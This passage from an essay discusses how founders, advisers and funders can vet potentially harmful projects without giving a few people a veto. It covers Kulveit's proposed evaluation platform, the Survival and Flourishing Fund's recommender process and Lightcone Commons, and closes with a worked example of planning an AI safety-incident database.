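People who give up quietly are a bigger problem for anyone trying to judge the field, because they leave no record. For example, 50 of 100 people with dissenting proposals might drop them after a discouraging private conversation, while the other 50 go public and 40 of those get a fair hearing. Anyone who studies only the public cases will find that 80% went well. But the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 40%, if all the private conversations were unfair, to 90%, if they were all fair and good arguments changed people's minds, as one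 did for Connor Leahy.

One commenter on Cremer's post thought the paper's treatment was mostly acceptable, since nobody had forced the pair to do anything and the paper was now out. Another pointed out that this argument would excuse almost any pressure, because the public never sees the papers that pressure succeeds in stopping. When a reader asked the anonymous critics of 2023 for more examples of suppressed work, they replied that suppression was the reason there were so few. This was the opposite mistake, because there would also be few examples if nobody had suppressed anything.

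According to Cremer's post, many people privately thanked her and Kemp for a paper they would not have dared to write, and some agreed with its arguments but asked her not to mention their names. The anonymous critics said that several of them lived on insecure grants. This is decent evidence that people were afraid to dissent, and fear alone can keep a good proposal from being heard. It is much weaker evidence that funders would have punished them, and Cremer looked for such evidence without finding it.

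## How can projects be checked without giving a few people a veto?

Founders can take advice seriously without needing anyone's permission if they decide beforehand whose advice will count and what would make them stop. Advisers and funders can help by keeping advice separate from funding decisions. This takes time, mostly from people who are already busy.

### What a founder can do

A founder should write a list of advisers before sending the plan to anyone. For a series of videos about extinction risk, the list might include an AI safety campaigner, a former civil servant, a university researcher and someone who has run public health campaigns. If possible, no two advisers should share a funder or an employer, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The founder then counts every reply and treats silence as neither approval nor objection.

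Fixing the list of advisers in advance prevents a founder from asking more people until some agree. The founder could still fill the list with friends, so a likely critic should choose one or two of the names. However, outsiders need more explanation, and each extra reader could leak a hazardous detail. Someone who has found a dangerous method may have to settle for two advisers who already know about it, even if both work for the same laboratory.

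Each adviser should read the same page and answer in writing before talking to the others, so that their views stay independent. The founder can then share the answers without names and let the advisers revise their own. Consulting five advisers for half an hour each takes two and a half hours of experienced people's time, which is reasonable for a national campaign but far too much for a reading group.

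On the page, the founder should ask advisers separately how likely the project is to leave things worse than if nobody did it, and how likely it is to achieve its aim. The answers distinguish unpromising projects from dangerous ones only if advisers are honest, so the founder should also ask how the harm would happen. An answer like "The committee's chair refuses to meet groups that have attacked her in public" is more useful than "It could backfire", because the founder can check it and avoid the problem by changing a script.

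This favours advisers who are good at explaining themselves, and some real hazards are secret or hard to explain. If an adviser can't give details, the founder can ask for a second person who already knows them to confirm that the worry is serious.

Finally, the founder should start with a version they can undo. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who are unsure about a piece of work share it privately with a chosen group instead of posting it. It also warns that fast growth is hard to reverse, because shrinking means dismissing staff. Showing a video privately to thirty people may reveal that it is confusing, but not how a hostile newspaper would use it.

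### What advisers and funders can do

An adviser who also influences grants should say which role they are speaking in. A founder is much freer to go ahead after hearing "I wouldn't do this, but I'd still consider funding it" than after hearing only "I wouldn't do this." Funders can also say whether a refusal is final, whether a revised plan could succeed, and whether they will pass their opinion on to other funders. These assurances depend on funders keeping their word, and a nervous founder may not believe them.

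Written reasons are easier to answer, but they take longer than a quick "no" and can embarrass the writer if they become public, so funders often don't give them. A second opinion should come from someone who hasn't heard the first verdict, and preferably not from someone the first adviser picked.

In 2022 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum drafted a refusal letter for projects that a grantmaker thinks might do harm. The commenter thought refusing without explanation was a terrible way to prevent harm, because an applicant with some connections could find money elsewhere, especially in a fashionable field like AI. In the letter, the funder tells the applicant that it sees great risks in the project, copies in a specialist who understands both the subject and the unilateralist's curse, and offers a call about those risks and how to reduce them. The funder also suggests career coaching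 and asks the applicant not to take the refusal too personally. The commenter would send the letter only to people who seemed likely to go ahead with the project anyway.

One reply welcomed the idea. Its writer's co-founder was already doing similar work with the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, but they were less open about why they were getting in touch. The writer thought well-meaning people could struggle to interpret such vague signals.

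The letter is clearly better than silence, but the draft doesn't identify a specific risk and leaves the details for the call. Adding a sentence on how the harm would happen would let the applicant start fixing the plan or show it to somebody else. The specialist's job is also partly to talk the applicant out of the project, so the call is not an independent second opinion. Qualified specialists are also scarce. A funder that rejected 689 applications, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did in the round discussed above, and worried about harm in 5% of them would need to offer 34 calls.

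### Kulveit's evaluation platform

Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI safety researcher, proposed a more public system in 2019. He had noticed that well-connected people got feedback by sharing a document with a few of the right colleagues, while outsiders applied for grants and got rejections with little explanation. His platform would have given anyone an evaluation, with no promise of funding and no official seal of approval. Each idea would go through six steps:

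1. Someone spends about 15 minutes screening it for information hazards and obvious unsuitability.
2. Two referees spend two to five hours each on written reviews, one about the project's problems and the other about its benefits.
3. The proposal and both reviews go on the forum anonymously for about a week of public comment, and the founder can reply.
4. A panel spends about 90 minutes rating the project and says which arguments it found most important.
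5. If the panel disagrees, more senior people in the field discuss the case.
6. The platform publishes the result.

Evaluators could use a second stage to judge whether the team suits the idea. They could then tell a founder that the idea is good but someone else should try it.

Assigning one referee to find faults makes criticism less awkward, since everyone knows the referee had to write it. But a critical review shouldn't by itself count as an objection, because a referee told to look for problems will find some in every project. The panel can learn only from the quality of the arguments. Kulveit's design allows for this by separating the people who set out the arguments from the people who judge them.

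The design also saves expert time. The planned trial of ten projects would have taken the referees 40 to 100 hours in total, and Kulveit was looking for five to eight volunteers who could each give 15 to 20 hours. Panel members would have needed only about 15 hours each.

The screening is much weaker. A volunteer with 15 minutes may not recognise the detail that makes a proposal dangerous, and the next public step is a forum post that anyone can copy. The fifth step also returns the hardest cases to the senior people whose influence the platform was supposed to reduce. They would at least see both reviews and a week of comments before deciding, and the public could compare their decision with the arguments.

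One commenter supported the general idea but thought the procedure was too rigid, and wanted a submission form, a detailed call for projects and some committed funders before Kulveit recruited volunteers. A co-founder of the EA Angel Group, which showed small projects to donors, worried that under any central system of approval, people might be afraid to support a project that the evaluators disliked, and that the evaluators would often be wrong. He had seen few obviously harmful projects in five years. Kulveit replied that the danger came from a small fraction of projects, mostly those meant to affect the long-term future, and that judging these took more expertise than recognising a competent team.

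They also disagreed about money. Kulveit wanted to keep feedback apart from funding because he thought people give too much weight to a funder's opinion, and he used the discussion itself as an example. Oliver Habryka, who worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, disliked the plan and had suggested that the fund could put $20,000 into a different one. Kulveit asked whether an offer like that wouldn't influence people, at least unconsciously.

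Another reader predicted that the proposal would go nowhere and that somebody would reinvent it six months later, as usually happened with volunteer projects. Kulveit had hoped to begin the trial within about two weeks. He later added a note that a second version was likely, but gave no trial results in it. He said that reaching agreement was a large part of the problem. Many designs were possible, each with some serious drawback, and he cared more about having a platform than about any particular feature.

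### How one enthusiast can move money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has run its grant process since 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. It gave out about $2 million in its first round and expected to give nearly $20 million in its main 2024 round, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

The fund recruits several evaluators, called recommenders. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be after the project has received a given amount. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much of his money each should direct. Participants then take turns giving to whichever remaining option they value most, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, has been a recommender four times.

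Suppose two recommenders can each direct $1 million. One thinks the first $200,000 for a video series is the best use of money in the whole round, and the other thinks the series is worthless. The series gets $200,000 from the enthusiast's $1 million. The sceptic may persuade the enthusiast to lower that valuation, or persuade Tallinn to trust the enthusiast less, but can't block the grant by valuing it at zero. If both liked the series, they would share the cost and have more left for other projects.

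The effect on errors depends on how favourable a recommender's estimate must be before they fund a project. The table uses the earlier assumptions, with good projects worth +1 and harmful ones worth −1. It also assumes that there are twelve independent recommenders, as many as the fund had in 2025, and that one favourable estimate is enough to fund a project.

| Estimate one recommender needs | Good projects left unfunded | Harmful projects funded |
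|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | almost none | 87% |
| Above +1 | 0.02% | 24% |
| Above +2 | 13% | 1.6% |

If recommenders funded every project they mildly approved of, this process would be subject to the unilateralist's curse. A limited budget makes them more demanding, because each grant leaves less money for other projects. A large increase in donations could therefore make the process riskier, unless the number of excellent applications grew as fast.

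On these assumptions, averaging all twelve estimates would be better still, with errors of about 0.03% in each direction. The best argument for relying on one enthusiast is that some recommenders know more than others. One may have worked with the applicant for a year while the other eleven have only skimmed the application, and an average would give the only informed opinion just one-twelfth of the weight. But the same rule means that if a charming founder fools one recommender, the other eleven can argue against the project but can't block it.

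The fund hedges by adding a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. This recommender directed about a tenth of the $34 million recommended in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Averaging helps projects that many people like but few rank first. The research group FAR AI got $676,000 from the simulated recommender and $243,000 from the human recommenders.

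The recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks. Of the 88 grants announced, 33 had support from only one track, although more than one person in that track may have been in favour. Recommenders could also publicly dissociate themselves from a grant. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a company that was still recommended for $667,000, and one did so for a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology. A rule that let any one recommender block a grant would have stopped both.

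No recommender has a veto, but Tallinn decides whose enthusiasm counts. The fund had expected the three recommenders on its Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of power, to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million. The three on the Fairness Track, which is about using AI to help disadvantaged people, had the same expected budget and directed $1.8 million.

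### The process in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its main round has six recommenders on the general track and three on each of the other two, and separate rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. The recommenders change between rounds, so a founder who applies again will probably have some new evaluators.

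Applicants usually need a small advance, called a speculation grant, before their application is evaluated. Any one of a group of trusted people, chosen by Tallinn or a fund adviser, can approve it. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, though that figure doesn't show how many applicants were refused. A recommender can add an application that lacks the advance, but rarely does. Getting evaluated therefore also depends on finding one supporter, which is easier for founders whom these people already know.

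Recommenders must at least skim every application that gets through. In 2026 there were more than 200, and the fund expects each recommender to work about 30 hours, which is about nine minutes per application if they do nothing else. Mowshowitz often spent much longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. He thought the process "was clearly breaking down" because of the number of applications, though his overall opinion of it remained positive. Another 2026 recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process was slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but rated its decisions as moderately good, probably worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

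Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 and had decided its first round of grants by November. The platform uses the same basic method with many funders instead of one main donor. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field and recommend organisations that never applied, and no funder can block another's grant. These rules save time and give founders more chances, but the people who would have noticed a hazard may never open the application. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so they earn nothing directly for a good warning.

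Applications can leak as well, because by default every funder and evaluator on the platform can read them and may show them to outside referees. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* tells applicants to leave out highly sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

### An incident database, from plan to launch

Suppose two former employees of an AI company want to build a public database of safety incidents. Staff at any AI company could submit reports through a web form, and each report would appear online within a day under the company's name. The founders describe the plan on one page and mark the steps they couldn't undo, such as publishing a report. They could delete the report later, but by then other people might have copied it and the employer might have worked out who sent it.

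The founders first check for similar projects. One is OAISIS, which helps people inside AI companies raise concerns and was recommended for $251,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The founders ask OAISIS what it has learned and whether a joint project would be better. OAISIS has no plans for a public database, so they continue.

They choose five advisers: a university security researcher, an employment lawyer, a doctor who ran a confidential reporting scheme for hospitals, a former manager at an AI company, and a policy researcher. A critic of the idea suggested the manager. All five answer separately.

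The security researcher expects serious harm, because a report on how a model got round its safeguards could teach others to do the same. This risk should change the plan, so the founders decide to publish what happened and how serious it was, but send the technical steps only to the company. The doctor warns that a bitter former employee could invent an incident, so the founders will ask for a document or a second witness and give the company a week to respond before they publish.

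The policy researcher thinks few people will use the form and that AI companies will find it irritating. The founders can overrule both objections. Low use would waste some of their time, and they can measure use in a small trial. Irritation would count as a harm only if the researcher could say what it would lead a company to do, such as ending its cooperation with outside testers. The researcher also says a certain funder won't like the database. That is useful for the founders to know when they apply for money, but it has no bearing on whether the project is harmful.

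The lawyer's objection is the most serious. Perhaps only six people knew about a particular fault in a given week, so readers could work out who wrote the report, and that person might then be dismissed or sued. The founders offer to remove dates and job titles, but the lawyer doubts that this is enough. They test these edits on reports of ten old incidents, with the permission of the people who describe them. Two former colleagues read the edited reports and correctly name who wrote four of them.

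The founders should now stop the public database. The lawyer and the doctor both expect serious harm, which meets a two-out-of-five rule, but the lawyer's objection alone would have been enough, because the test shows that the harm is likely, it would fall on people who trusted the founders, and nobody could reverse it. Enthusiasm from the other three advisers would not reduce the risk that the authors are identified.

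The founders then propose a smaller project. They will collect reports privately and publish a summary twice a year, listing a type of incident only if staff at three or more companies have reported it. They won't record names, because a court could order them to hand those over. This makes false reports harder to detect, and the founders accept that the summaries will be less reliable. The lawyer now thinks the risk to staff is small, and the security researcher and the doctor are also satisfied.

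The former manager still objects that companies might respond to any outside reporting by letting fewer employees see internal incident records, which would make faults harder to catch. This harm is real and could plausibly happen, so the founders can't dismiss it as they did the policy researcher's doubts. But none of the other advisers expects a twice-yearly summary to have that effect, and the founders can close the form if it does, so they can reasonably overrule the manager and begin with five companies. They will ask everyone who reports an incident whether access to internal records has narrowed, and they agree in writing to close the form if most of the people reporting from any one company say it has.

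They leave real reports out of their grant applications. If one recommender backs them and another publicly objects, they should ask the objector for reasons and not take the grant as proof that the form is safe. They can try another funder if one turns them down because it expects few reports. But if a funder turns them down because it has found a new way to identify who wrote a report, they should test that method before opening the form, even if someone else is willing to pay. They also send the final plan and the test results to all five advisers, so the manager can respond before the first report arrives.
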